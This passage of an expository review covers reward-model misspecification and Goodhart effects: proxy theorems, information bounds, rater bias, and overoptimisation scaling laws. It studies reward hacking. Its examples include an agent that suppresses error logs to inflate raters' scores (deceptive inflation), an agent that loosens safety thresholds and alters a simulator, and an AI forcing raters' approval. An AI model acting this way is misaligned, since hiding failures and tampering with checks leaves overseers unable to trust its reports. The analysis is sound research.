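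They prove that whenever V gives no state a perfect score of 1, one wrong score is enough for such a disaster. If some states are perfect, an overrated bad state can only tie with them, because U can't exceed 1 either. The disaster is then certain only if U also underrates every perfect state, which takes eleven errors if there are ten perfect states. Like the results of Fluri and colleagues, these theorems show that a terrible proxy can pass a strict test, but they don't show how often training produces one.

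Cross and colleagues recommend limiting optimisation, for instance with a quantilizer, which picks at random from some top-scoring share of the available actions. If U overrates one of a thousand outcomes so badly that it ranks first, a maximiser always picks it, while a quantilizer choosing among the top ten picks it 10% of the time.

### Changing the proxy along the way

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest is to hold the ignored features constant. V then changes only through the features that U counts, so a suitable U rises and falls exactly with V. A NeurIPS reviewer objected that this can be undesirable even when it is possible. For example, if the height of a growing tree is an ignored feature, the AI has to keep cutting the tree to hold its height constant.

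The other remedy is to keep replacing the proxy. A feature's "sensitivity" at a given moment is the extra V from spending a little more of the limited resources on it. At (4, 2) in the two-feature example, y is four times as sensitive as x, so the designers should stop rewarding x and start rewarding y. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the proxy always covers the most and least sensitive features, and everything else stays fixed, the world converges on the best feasible state. The proof also requires compactness and smooth, suitably curved functions. But measuring sensitivity requires knowing V, as the same referee pointed out, and designers who knew V could use it as the reward.

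Neth's less demanding proposal is to stop optimising when V starts to fall and then look for a better proxy. This requires knowing only whether V is rising or falling. On the path through (4, 2), it would stop the optimiser near a V of 6. It works less well when harm is delayed or when other events also affect V. The periodic relabelling that Ziegler and colleagues used is a practical method similar to both ideas, because new comparisons can reveal that a feature has started to get worse.

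### Suboptimal, harmful and catastrophic

Whether a proxy has failed depends on what we compare it with. Neth defines the "ideal proxy loss" as the best feasible V minus the V that results from optimising the proxy, and the "actual proxy loss" as the current V minus that same result. In the two-feature example, the ideal loss is 2.4 from either starting point. The actual loss is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25 from (2, 2), which is a gain. If the ideal loss outweighs the effort of working out V and maximising it, the designers should do that instead of using the proxy.

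Neither measure separates a mishap from a disaster. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) proposed a scale that does in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*. Its upper end, the *baseline value*, is how well things go if nobody deploys the AI. Its lower end, the *orthogonal value*, is the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want, formally one drawn from the simplest probability distribution that carries no information about V. Performance is "η-catastrophic" if it is at least a fraction η of the way down from the baseline value to the orthogonal value.

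A robot that knocks over a vase falls slightly below the baseline. In the paper's example from the building game *Minecraft*, people have spent a long time constructing a city, and the orthogonal value is roughly that of a world filled with random blocks. In an artificial grid world, the calculated baseline is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so performance of 3.9 or less is 0.5-catastrophic.

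Marklund and colleagues chose this lower end over the worst possible outcome because the worst outcome would be appropriate for a malicious AI, and they are concerned with an AI that destroys what people value as a side effect. They first tried defining the lower end as the result of a highly capable agent pursuing an unrelated goal, but dropped that definition because it depends on what such an agent would achieve, which is not obvious.

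### How much information a safe proxy needs

In March 2026 the same three researchers had proved a theorem about how much information a proxy must contain to make a highly capable agent safe. In their model, an outcome is a whole future history. The designers fix the proxy, U, in advance, without knowing exactly which outcomes will be possible. The agent knows how the world works and chooses the policy with the highest expected U.

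The theorem measures how much information U contains about V by their *mutual information*, the average number of bits by which knowing U shortens a full description of V. It is zero if the two are unrelated. A message of k bits can supply at most k bits of information about V, so one comparison between two answers supplies at most one bit. But a reward model built from a language model also has what that model learned about people from its training text.

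The other ingredient is *attainability*. This is the highest probability with which a fully informed agent could bring about a particular outcome, averaged over all the ways the world might be. Let p be the attainability of the most attainable outcome. The theorem is

I(V; U) ≥ (1/p) · D(v‖m),

where D(v‖m) = v log₂(v/m) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − m)).

Here v is the average V that counts as safe, and m is the average V achieved by an agent whose reward function carries no information about V, plus half the standard deviation of the V it achieves. D is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability v and one that lands heads with probability m.

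Suppose every outcome is either safe (V = 1) or unsafe (V = 0), one in a million is safe, and the designers want a safe result at least half the time. V then has an average of 0.000001 and a standard deviation of 0.001, so m is about 0.0005 and D is about 4.5 bits. If p is also one in a million, U must contain at least 4.5 million bits of information about V, or about 560 kilobytes. The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

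| Case | Minimum information in U |
|---|---|
| As above | 4.5 million bits |
| One outcome in a trillion is safe | 9.5 million bits |
| One outcome in ten is safe | 0.2 million bits |
| p is one in a billion | 4.5 billion bits |
| p is one in ten | 45 bits |

The amount of information required depends far more on attainability than on the rarity of safe outcomes, which affects it only logarithmically. Suppose the designers list outcomes they know to be safe and have U score these above everything else. Specifying one safe outcome takes about 20 bits, because one in a million is safe. But the agent probably can't bring about any given outcome on the list. If the probability p that it can is one in a million, the designers need about 690,000 entries, or about 14 million bits, for an even chance that at least one is attainable. By the theorem, any scheme needs at least 4.5 million bits.

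The three researchers apply this to a coding agent. They suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of entries, which would make a safe proxy impossible in practice. The terabyte figure is misleading because the bound depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long their descriptions are. If half of all outcomes are safe, one bit is enough to pick out a safe one, even if describing it in full would take terabytes.

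### What independence across outcomes assumes

The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution. Learning that one outcome is good therefore provides no information about the reward of any other, even one that differs from it by a single word.

The independence assumption builds in much of the separate-function picture. Suppose people label a million outcomes and developers train U on the labels. Under independence, U and V are unrelated on every outcome outside that million, regardless of the learning algorithm or the quality of the labels. Kwa defended the noise picture by arguing that U agrees with V in training because of real features of the data. Independence leaves no such features for a learner to find, so U cannot generalise. The theorem shows how much harm this does when the agent is capable, but it can't be evidence that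 reward models fail to generalise.

The bound can fail without the assumption. Suppose V is a weighted sum of ten known features, with each weight written in 20 bits. V then contains at most 200 bits, so a U with 200 bits of information can match it everywhere, including on outcomes nobody has labelled. The 4.5 million bits were needed only because V's value for each outcome was a separate fact.

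The paper acknowledges this limitation and offers a second theorem in response, which sorts outcomes into known groups. V is the same for every outcome in a group, so one label reveals V for the whole group, but V is still independent across groups. The bound has the same form, except that p is now the attainability of the most attainable *group*.

They argue that grouping is unlikely to help much. If similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together, a group is about as hard to reach as any one of its members, so p hardly changes. The defence depends mostly on this correlation. Suppose a group contains 1,000 outcomes, each with a one in a thousand chance of being possible. If they are all possible or all impossible together, p for the group is also one in a thousand, and a D of 4.5 bits gives a bound of 4,500 bits. If they are independent, the chance that at least one is possible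 is 63%, and the bound drops to about 7 bits.

Which case is closer to the truth depends on how broad the groups are. The group "the AI answers the question and the world otherwise carries on as before" includes a huge variety of histories, some of which are possible in nearly any circumstances. If a reward model could recognise that group reliably, and its members were about equally good, the theorem would require very little information. But recognising the group reliably is difficult when an agent is searching for histories that only look like members.

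They also argue that designers can fix any failure they know about, but there are too many possible failures to list. They imagine an agent whose reward depends on having few power outages. Most outages happen because equipment shuts itself down for protection, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds and then alters the simulator that would have exposed the danger. A rule against loosening thresholds would stop this plan but leave others open. This is a good argument against lists of prohibitions. How well it applies to a learned reward model depends on whether the failures have something in common that the model can learn from ratings. The assumption of independence between groups rules out any such common feature.

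### Why a less capable agent can do better

The same work contains a more hopeful theorem about a distribution over policies. The distribution is built by giving equal probability to the policies that look best to someone who has only general expectations about V, then multiplying each policy's probability by e^(λ · its expected U) and rescaling. This is the KL-penalised solution from RLHF, with λ in place of 1/β, so a small λ means little optimisation pressure.

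The researchers prove that U can be useful however little information it contains. For any limit above zero on the mutual information, some U within the limit and some positive λ together give a higher expected V than the starting policies do. The only condition is that some of the starting policies might really be better than others. The researchers call this "Goldilocks' law" and take it as a reason to constrain what agents can do, for example by penalizing departures from a base policy or stopping training early.

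The proof sets the proxy U equal to ηV plus normal noise independent of V, where V is true performance and η is a small positive number. For small λ, expected V then rises with λ at a rate of η times the variance of V among the starting policies. The result doesn't cover every weak proxy, because optimizing a proxy that is negatively correlated with V would lower expected V from the start.

A proxy with independent, light-tailed noise can also lead to catastrophe, even though such noise never makes selection worse than picking an outcome at random. Suppose η is 0.1, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and one outcome in a million is safe. An agent that picks the top-scoring outcome out of a billion will find one that scores about 6. A safe outcome is 1.8 times as likely as an unsafe one to score that high, so selection raises the chance of safety only from 1 in a million to 1.8 in a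 million.

In practice, the starting point is usually better than a random outcome, because people have shaped the world to suit themselves and most simple behaviour leaves it roughly as it was. Marklund and colleagues observe that a *Minecraft* player who pressed buttons at random would hardly damage the city. If ordinary behaviour is safe 90% of the time, an agent that can reach any of a billion outcomes but has only a weak proxy for choosing among them will do far worse than one that can do very little. For a chatbot under a tight KL penalty, the starting point is the ordinary text of the base model, and the same weak proxy can improve on it. The theorem guarantees that a helpful λ exists for some proxy, but designers would have to find it without being able to observe V directly.

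## What human ratings teach a reward model

How far a reward model's agreement with the intended objective, V, extends beyond familiar outputs depends on what caused the agreement. Suppose people rate summaries of news articles. They want accurate summaries, but they read quickly and rarely check a summary against the article. A reward model could predict their ratings because it has learned

- to recognise accuracy, which is the concept the designers intended,
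- to predict the verdict of a hurried reader, which is the process that produces the ratings, or
- to recognise some other feature that tends to go with high ratings, such as length.

On ordinary summaries, these would give similar scores. On unusual ones they can differ.

| New summary | Learned accuracy | Learned readers' verdicts | Learned length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, with an error readers would notice | Low | Low | High |
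| Long, with an error readers would miss | Low | High | High |
| Short and accurate | High | High | Low |

If the model has learned to reward accuracy, its remaining mistakes may behave like noise. If it has learned to reward length, it has learned a different objective, but more ratings can correct this because readers will reject long, bad summaries when they see them. A model that has learned to predict readers' verdicts is harder to fix. It can generalise perfectly, predicting how people would rate outputs unlike any in its training data, and still overrate every output whose errors people would miss. More ratings from the same readers would only make it better at predicting their verdicts.

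### Predictable mistakes

*AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) lists reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. In point 20, Yudkowsky argues that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so a model that learns to predict their ratings accurately also learns their errors. He adds that perfectly maximising whatever earns high ratings would kill the raters.

Training doesn't remove these mistakes. When a system has a false belief about the world, its predictions fail and training corrects it, but nothing similar corrects a wrong objective. In the summary example, if a reward model predicts that readers will dislike a summary they actually like, it incurs a loss and the next update adjusts it. But if readers like a summary with a made-up statistic, nothing in training treats the statistic as an error.

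Point 20 makes two claims, one about what ratings contain and one about what happens if an AI maximises them. In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, Wentworth noted that training on ratings could still work even if both claims are true, because the trained AI might end up pursuing something other than the ratings.

He didn't expect that to happen, because whenever happiness and high ratings call for different actions in training, pursuing the ratings earns more reward.

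Wentworth was describing an AI's goals, but the argument applies even more directly to a reward model, which developers explicitly train to predict ratings. Suppose that in 2% of comparisons something fools the raters, and they choose the worse answer 90% of the time. A model of true quality assigns that choice a probability of 10%, so its average loss on these comparisons is 2.08. A model that predicts the raters' mistakes assigns it 90% and has a loss of 0.33. The 20 such comparisons in a data set of 1,000 are enough to make the recorded choices about 10^15 times as probable under the model that predicts the mistakes.

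The model of true quality is simpler, but an ideal learner that weighs simplicity against fit would accept about 50 extra bits of complexity to fit those 20 comparisons. With 100,000 comparisons, it would accept about 5,000 bits, or a paragraph of 600 characters. A rule like "readers don't check statistics" takes much less than that. A neural network, however, might find the rule for true quality first and stop training before it learned the exceptions.

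Tyre made a similar objection about AI agents. Early in training, an AI wouldn't have a detailed model of the rating process. It would learn from individual cases that stabbing and shooting people are bad, and might generalise to a rule against violating people's bodily autonomy. He thought such rules might persist even after the AI understood where its ratings came from. He noted that this hope required the AI to generalise enough, but not too much. If it generalised too little, it might learn not to stab people with pine-handled knives but still stab them with birch-handled ones. If it generalised too far, it would treat every example as evidence about the rating process and pursue high ratings instead.

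Wentworth replied that punishing bad behaviour in simulations might not help. An AI that could force simulated raters to press the thumbs-up button wouldn't do so if it understood that real people outside the simulation would rate this badly. After training, the same reasoning would lead it to force the real raters to press the button. This requires an AI that understands its own training in detail, and Tyre remained unconvinced that training would remove every simpler motive.

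### Whether enough examples would settle the matter

Tyre had hoped that a trillion varied examples would be enough even without an exact definition of happiness. Wentworth answered with a story about Alice, who asks for a "flurgle" without knowing whether she means a chair, a petunia, a volcano or a whale. Bob gives her a petunia, which may not satisfy her even though she is unsure what she wants. Tyre replied that training data provide much more information than a single undefined word, more like Alice and Bob playing a million rounds of twenty questions.

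A million yes-or-no answers could pick out one possibility from an enormous number, but only if the questions cover the relevant dimension and the answers are right. If every happy person in the examples is conscious, the data can't show whether consciousness matters, however many examples there are. If Alice always answers questions about size incorrectly, more questions will make Bob more confident in an object of the wrong size. Tyre's argument is strongest where raters can see every feature they care about and those features all vary in the data.

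The two of them agreed that ratings from omniscient people would remove the pressure to learn the raters' mistakes. Wentworth pointed out that the ratings would still not determine whether the AI learned to aim for happy people or for ratings that indicate people are happy. These would always occur together during training, but afterwards one could occur without the other.

### Random errors and consistent ones

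More data help if raters' errors are random, but not if raters consistently make the same error. If 101 people each have an independent 60% chance of choosing the better of two answers, the majority chooses it 98% of the time. But if a shared misconception lowers that chance to 40%, the majority chooses the worse answer 98% of the time.

A reward model is rarely trained on many ratings of the same answer, but training on many similar answers can also average out random mistakes. Suppose raters are wrong about 20% of summaries. If the mistakes are unrelated to what the summaries contain, the best guess about an accurate summary is still that raters will like it. If raters are instead wrong about every summary with invented statistics, and those make up the same 20%, the model can learn to give such summaries high scores.

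Random errors in the ratings shrink the differences between scores. If people accidentally press the wrong button 30% of the time, a 95% preference appears in the data as 68%, and the fitted difference in score shrinks from 2.9 to 0.75. With enough data, the better answer still scores higher as long as the error rate is below 50%. A developer can compensate for the smaller difference by weakening the KL penalty.

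Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) showed in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* how much random labelling error a neural network can tolerate. They trained image classifiers on data that contained many randomly labelled images for each correctly labelled one. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a network trained with 100 random labels for every correct one still classified 91% of test images correctly. On CIFAR-10, a harder collection of small photographs, a larger network exceeded 85% with ten random labels for every correct one.

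MNIST has ten digits, so a tenth of the random labels are correct by chance. With 100 random labels for each reliable one, the right digit gets 11 labels out of 101 on average, and each wrong digit gets 10. The network can learn from that small lead if the data set is large. To reach 90% accuracy, it needed about 2,000 reliable labels when there were ten random ones for each, and about 10,000 when there were fifty.

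Rolnick and colleagues also tested errors in which some wrong digits were more common than others, so that a 4, for instance, might often be labeled 9. They used 20 noisy labels for each reliable one. Accuracy stayed close to its level with uniform noise until the most common wrong label was nearly as common as the right one. When the two were equally common, accuracy fell to about 50%, as expected if the network's choice between them was random.

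### What the label-noise experiments imply for ratings

Optimistic AI researchers took these experiments as evidence that biased ratings would slightly reduce performance rather than cause a disaster. Critics replied that Rolnick and colleagues had always kept the right label at least as common as any wrong one. Point 20 concerns cases where most raters make the same mistake, which the network would presumably learn.

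The optimists answered that labelling some 4s as 9s is also a regular, easily described error, yet it did little harm when it affected a minority of the labels. The critics attributed this to how researchers score classifiers. If 20% of the 4s have the label 9, a well-trained network shown a 4 assigns a probability of about 20% to 9. The test counts only the most probable label, which is still 4, so it doesn't reveal that the network has learned the error. This explanation is incomplete, because accuracy on harder image collections fell noticeably even when the right label was clearly the most common. One possible reason is that noise slows learning, so the network needs more data.

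The critics' explanation matters more for reward models than for classifiers, because a reward model turns the frequency of each choice into a score, with no final step that discards minority errors. Suppose two answers are equally good, but one flatters the reader and raters choose it 60% of the time. The flattering answer then scores 0.41 higher. If the starting model was equally likely to give either answer, the best policy with β = 0.1 gives the flattering one 58 times as often.

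The experiments also left out the most worrying type of error, which depends on the particular example being labeled. Rolnick and colleagues let the wrong labels depend on which digit an image showed but not on the particular image. A rater persuaded by a confident tone makes errors that depend on the particular answer, and a policy can learn to produce more of the answers that the rater misjudges.

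Researchers on both sides also cited a closer analogy from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues trained strong language models on labels from weaker ones, as a stand-in for people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. The strong models often did better than their supervisors, even though the weak models' mistakes had a pattern that a stronger model might learn. The strongest models copied fewer of those mistakes.

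One critic estimated from the published charts that on language tasks the weak supervisor was right about 60% of the time. A typical strong model agreed with about 90% of its correct labels and 70% of its wrong ones. The strong model was therefore wrong on about 34% of questions, compared with 40% for its supervisor, and it shared the supervisor's error on 28 of those 34 percentage points. Some questions are hard for both models, and the strong model would have got some of them wrong even with perfect labels, so 28 points is an upper limit on the errors caused by copying. The results show that a learner can improve on a flawed supervisor but can also copy many of its errors.

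### Raters who see only part of what happened

Errors can be predictable even if raters reason well. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) studies people who judge an AI's work from incomplete observations. These raters form a belief about what probably happened, work out its expected value and choose between options according to the Bradley–Terry model. The developer trains a reward model on these choices as if the raters had seen everything.

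In one example, an AI agent has to install a driver for a graphics card and then CUDA, a package for running programs on the card. The raters see only a log. The agent can skip CUDA, install it normally or install it with a command that suppresses error messages. If an installation fails with its error messages suppressed, the log looks the same as if the agent had never tried.

Suppose the outcomes have these values:

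- CUDA works: 6
- The agent doesn't try to install it: 0
- Installation fails with a visible error: −4
- Installation fails with a hidden error: −8, because the user has to find out what went wrong

Installation succeeds half the time, and a successful installation produces the same message whether or not the agent suppressed errors. When the log doesn't mention CUDA, raters think there is a 25% chance of a hidden failure and a 75% chance that the agent didn't try. They value a hidden failure at −8 and not trying at 0, so they value such a log at 0.25 × (−8) + 0.75 × 0 = −2.

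| What the agent does | Average true value | Average score from ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Skips CUDA | 0 | −2 |
| Installs it and shows errors | 1 | 1 |
| Installs it and hides errors | −1 | 2 |

Hiding errors is the worst policy but gets the highest score, because a visible failure scores −4 and a hidden one only −2. With these numbers, hiding errors scores highest whenever raters think a silent log has less than a 50% chance of concealing a failure. Lang and colleagues calculated the corresponding threshold for their own version and trained reward models on a simulated rater's choices. The agent's behaviour switched exactly at the predicted threshold.

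The raters' 25% estimate may be correct. Suppose a quarter of the silent logs in the training data came from hidden failures. A score of −2 is then 6 too high for those logs and 2 too low for the rest, so the errors average zero and the ratings are unbiased on the training distribution. Optimisation makes them badly biased, because the trained agent always tries to install CUDA and always hides errors. Every silent log then comes from a hidden failure, and its score is 6 too high.

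If raters knew the agent's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, their average score for it would be correct. In the example, they would treat every silent log as a failure, and hiding errors would score −1. Repeated labelling, as in the online training that Ziegler and colleagues used, could therefore fix the problem, but only if the raters find out about the hidden failures. A reward model trained once on the old ratings cannot learn to score silent logs lower.

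Lang and colleagues prove that if a policy is best according to such ratings but not truly best, it must have at least one of two faults compared with a truly best policy that doesn't get the best ratings. In *deceptive inflation*, raters overestimate the policy more, and it scores higher as a result. In *overjustification*, raters underestimate the policy less, but its true value is lower. For example, a doctoral student might overjustify by spending a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work was done, leaving no time to plan the next step. In the software setting, an agent might fill the log with unnecessary detail because raters don't trust a short one.

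The proof uses the error X = U − V, where U is the rated value and V is the true value. The policy with the best ratings has a higher average U and a lower average V than the truly best policy, so its average X is higher. That requires more overestimation, less underestimation or both. The same reasoning applies to any proxy, so the theorem identifies the possible failures but doesn't show that they will be large. Lang and colleagues add that the problem affects direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on people's choices without a separate reward model.

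### Correcting for what raters believed

If developers knew what raters believed, they could interpret the ratings differently. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) illustrates this with a 2017 experiment in which people trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. Watching on video, they sometimes approved when the hand was only between the ball and the camera. A standard reward model learns from this that putting the hand there is good. A developer who knew that the raters thought they saw a grasp could conclude that grasping is good and reward that instead.

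This doesn't always provide enough information. In the CUDA example, let h be the value of a hidden failure and s the value of not trying. A developer who knows the raters' beliefs can infer from the silent log's score that

0.25h + 0.75s = −2.

The true values, h = −8 and s = 0, satisfy this equation, but so do h = 4 and s = −4, which would make hiding errors the best policy. Unlimited ratings of the same log wouldn't distinguish the two pairs, but ratings of a different observation could. Suppose some silent logs also show that the computer was busy for ten minutes. Raters who see this raise their probability of a hidden failure to 75% and value these logs at −6. Then 0.75h + 0.25s = −6, and only the true values satisfy both equations.

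In Lang and colleagues' version, the ratings are ambiguous partly because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors. They tested the correction, which gives RLHF a correct model of the rater's beliefs, in four small simulated settings. It found the best policy in three, while standard RLHF found it in none. They attribute one of these successes to luck, because the ratings there were still ambiguous. They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, small mistakes about raters' beliefs cause only small mistakes about what the raters value. When ambiguity remains, the corrected method can choose a reward function that leads to worse behaviour than ignoring the raters' beliefs would.

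Nobody could write down a person's beliefs about every possible history of a computer system, so Lang and Forré describe beliefs in terms of *features*, such as whether a ball was grasped or whether a proof is correct. The value of an outcome is the sum of its features, each weighted by how much the person cares about it. The rating is the same sum, but with the features the person *believes* are present. This model also covers raters who see everything but can't understand it. If raters' beliefs vary in enough independent ways across observations, the ratings determine the value of every outcome.

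Lang and Forré also relax the requirement to know the raters' features exactly. The developer's model only needs to "cover" the true one, meaning it can represent every combination of values and ratings that the true one allows. A richer set of features can do this if a linear formula translates it into the raters' features and matches their beliefs. They suggest using the internal representations of a large AI model as the richer set, since other researchers have found that linear maps can extract human-interpretable features from them. They haven't tested this. A larger set of features creates more unknowns, so the developer needs more varied observations to remove the ambiguity.

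A more direct approach is to give raters better information. Lang and colleagues suggest mixing cheap ratings based on partial observations with expensive ones based on full observations, or letting raters question the AI about what happened. Questioning works only if raters can find out what the AI knows, which is an unsolved problem. Tyre asked whether fully solving this problem would make ratings safe. Wentworth answered that it might, but that the AI could still cause harm it had never considered.

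### Whether there is a true objective to learn

Calling a rating mistaken assumes that there is a correct answer. In *Reducing Goodhart*, a series of posts on the AI Alignment Forum, Steiner argues that people have no hidden function V that represents their true values. To infer someone's preferences, an observer has to decide what counts as part of the person, how to resolve contradictions and how to extend the preferences to unfamiliar situations. Different decisions lead to different values. In the last post, *Goodhart: Endgame*, Steiner adds that several accounts of what a person wants can all be acceptable, and they needn't be rival guesses about a single truth.

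As an example of unreliable ratings, Wentworth recalled from a textbook on the psychology of well-being that people's happiness during an activity doesn't match how happy they expected to be or remember being. At a theme park, queues might take up 95% of his time but only 30% of his memories. A new roller coaster that attracted longer queues could therefore make the visit less enjoyable but his memory of it better. Wentworth treated the remembered version as a distorted measure of what people want, but someone might reasonably care about having good memories.

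Steiner argues that the usual form of Goodhart's law doesn't help with designing an AI. Under that form, any AI whose objective differs from V will do things people don't want. If there is no V, this applies to every design, so the law can't be used to tell better designs from worse ones. He wants a version that describes the same bad behaviour without comparing the AI to a unique standard.

One reply is that his examples show that V is hard to infer, but V may still exist. Another is that assuming V exists is the favourable case. If optimising a proxy goes wrong even when there is a definite objective to approximate, it is unlikely to go better when there isn't one. The second reply justifies the warnings, but not the positive guarantees, such as the 2ε bound, which apply only once somebody has specified V.

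If two acceptable accounts of what people want differ by more than 2ε on some outcome, no reward model can be within ε of both on that outcome. Designers then have to choose between the accounts or keep the AI away from such outcomes. Where all acceptable accounts roughly agree, it still makes sense to call a reward model wrong. For example, hardly any account of what a user wants would rank a hidden installation failure above a visible one. In an experiment, researchers can avoid this ambiguity by choosing a particular function as V.

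## Experiments that optimise a proxy against a known reference

Once researchers choose a function as the intended objective V, they can score every output under both V and the proxy U. The usual choice is a large reward model, called the gold reward model. Researchers use it in place of people to label which of two answers is better, and train a smaller reward model, the proxy, on those labels. They then optimise a policy against the proxy and score the policy's outputs with the gold model. Human labellers would be too expensive for this, because detecting a small change in quality takes many comparisons at many stages of training.

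The gold model is usually much larger than the proxy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that this imitates the real situation, in which human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture.

### A gold score that rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, introduced this design at OpenAI. Their reference, called the gold model, had 6 billion parameters, and their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. The researchers used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and kept a tenth of the pairs for testing. Each label favoured the answer with the higher gold score, so the labels contained no random mistakes. The researchers shifted the scores so that the starting policy's average score was zero, and scaled the gold scores to have a variance of 1.

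In most runs the proxy score kept climbing while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Two formulas fitted the gold score well. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they are

- best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how fast further optimisation reduces that gain. Each method has its own values of α and β. The table uses made-up values to show what the formulas imply.

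| | Best-of-N (α = 1, β = 0.2) | Reinforcement learning (α = 1, β = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| KL at the peak | 6.25 | 106 |
| Gold score at the peak | 1.25 | 3.1 |
| KL at which the whole gain is lost | 25 | 786 |

Whatever the coefficients, the gain falls back to zero at four times the KL of the peak under the best-of-N formula, and at about 7.4 times under the reinforcement learning formula. Beyond that point the policy is worse than the one it started from. Nobody would get that far with best-of-N in this example, since a KL of 25 requires about 200 billion samples per prompt.

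Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000. This is a good test, but its range is smaller than the values of N suggest, because the KL rises only from about 6 to 10. The reinforcement learning formula must fail for very small d, where its slope becomes infinite. Gao and colleagues found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score.

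β decreased roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. Under reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on size, so a larger reward model mainly delayed the decline. In the example, lowering β from 0.3 to 0.25 nearly quadruples the KL at the peak, from 106 to 403.

More data also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, though the coefficients changed less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped a lot, but going through the same comparisons four times made no difference. Making the policy larger had little effect on overoptimisation. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started with a higher gold score, but both peaked at almost the same KL.

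The KL penalty worked like early stopping. It limited how far the policy moved, but at any given KL the gold score was no better than without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-N for the same improvement, so equal KL doesn't mean equal optimisation across the two methods. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

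These curves are hard to explain by independent, normally distributed noise alone, because the gold score would then keep rising with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues think that such noise explains why the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score from the start, and that extremal Goodhart explains most of the later fall, for instance when a proxy has learned to reward length. The curves alone don't prove this, because independent heavy-tailed errors can also make the gold score rise and then fall. However, such errors can't make it fall below its starting value, as both formulas eventually predict it will.

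### How much more data helps

The original experiments left open how the best achievable gold score depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived an answer from a very simple model. Every possible answer has a gold score drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each answer suits a given prompt with probability p. If developers have M comparisons and allow a KL divergence of K, the average gain of any policy is at most

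σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The limit involving K comes from an inequality about normal variables. A policy with KL divergence K can raise the average score by at most K/t + tσ²/2, for any positive t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The limit involving M arises because the comparisons cover few answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and on average at most 2pM of these suit the prompt. Because the scores are independent, the labels contain no information about answers outside the comparisons, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. A policy can do no better than pick the best covered answer, and the best of n normal draws averages at most σ√(2 log n) above the mean.

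Developers can get close to this limit by choosing about √(2M) answers and comparing every pair, which ranks them completely. For large M and K, picking the highest-ranked suitable answer gives a gain within a factor of about √2 of the limit. The formula also suggests that a data set can support optimisation up to a K of about log(pM). A smaller K wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

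Aouad and colleagues then tested how the gain depends on M. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. A 4-billion-parameter chatbot wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and they split each set of answers into 300 pairs, for a total of 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then used best-of-N on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, with N up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold score at any N.

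For the smallest proxy, they fitted four formulas to these peak scores, each with two free parameters.

| Gain grows in line with | R² (share of variation explained) |
|---|---|
| √log M | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The results clearly exclude growth in line with M or √M. They barely distinguish √log M from log M, because the two curves have almost the same shape between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. If both start and end at the same heights, the gap between them is at most about 4% of the total rise. Still, √log M fitted the larger proxies better by a statistically significant margin when the labels had no noise. When a third of the labels differed from the gold model's preference, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better. Replacing best-of-N with an idealised version of KL-penalised training made little difference.

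Selection among normal draws is a good description because extreme values of a normal distribution become rare so quickly. On average, the best of 10 draws is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5, the best of 1,000 is 3.2 and the best of 10,000 is 3.9. In this description, more comparisons let the reward model pick the best from a longer list, but lengthening an already long list adds little. The real gold scores weren't exactly normal. For all four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, the distribution had a longer tail of low scores than of high ones. The fit therefore suggests a thin upper tail but doesn't establish its exact shape. With an exponential upper tail, the best of n draws would grow in line with log n, which fits nearly as well.

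The formula's success is encouraging for the noise picture in one respect. None of the answers to the 128 test prompts appeared in the training data, yet the proxies picked out good ones, and more training data improved their choices. The proxies must have learned features of good answers that carry over across prompts. The model represents this only through p, since its answers otherwise have nothing in common. The result supports Kwa's argument that the proxy and V agree because of real features of the data.

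But the tests stayed close to the training distribution. The same chatbot wrote the training and test answers, and best-of-8,192 has a KL of only about 8. Aouad and colleagues also recorded only the highest gold score at any N, which leaves out any decline after the peak. The upper limit in their theory holds even for a proxy that has no information about answers outside its training data, so the formula is consistent both with proxies that generalise beyond that data and with proxies that don't. The experiments tested the dependence on M more thoroughly than they tested the combined formula. With K no higher than 8, the theory makes data the bottleneck at 300,000 comparisons only if p is below about 0.5%, and p is an abstraction that they didn't measure.

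### Accurate reward models can be poor teachers

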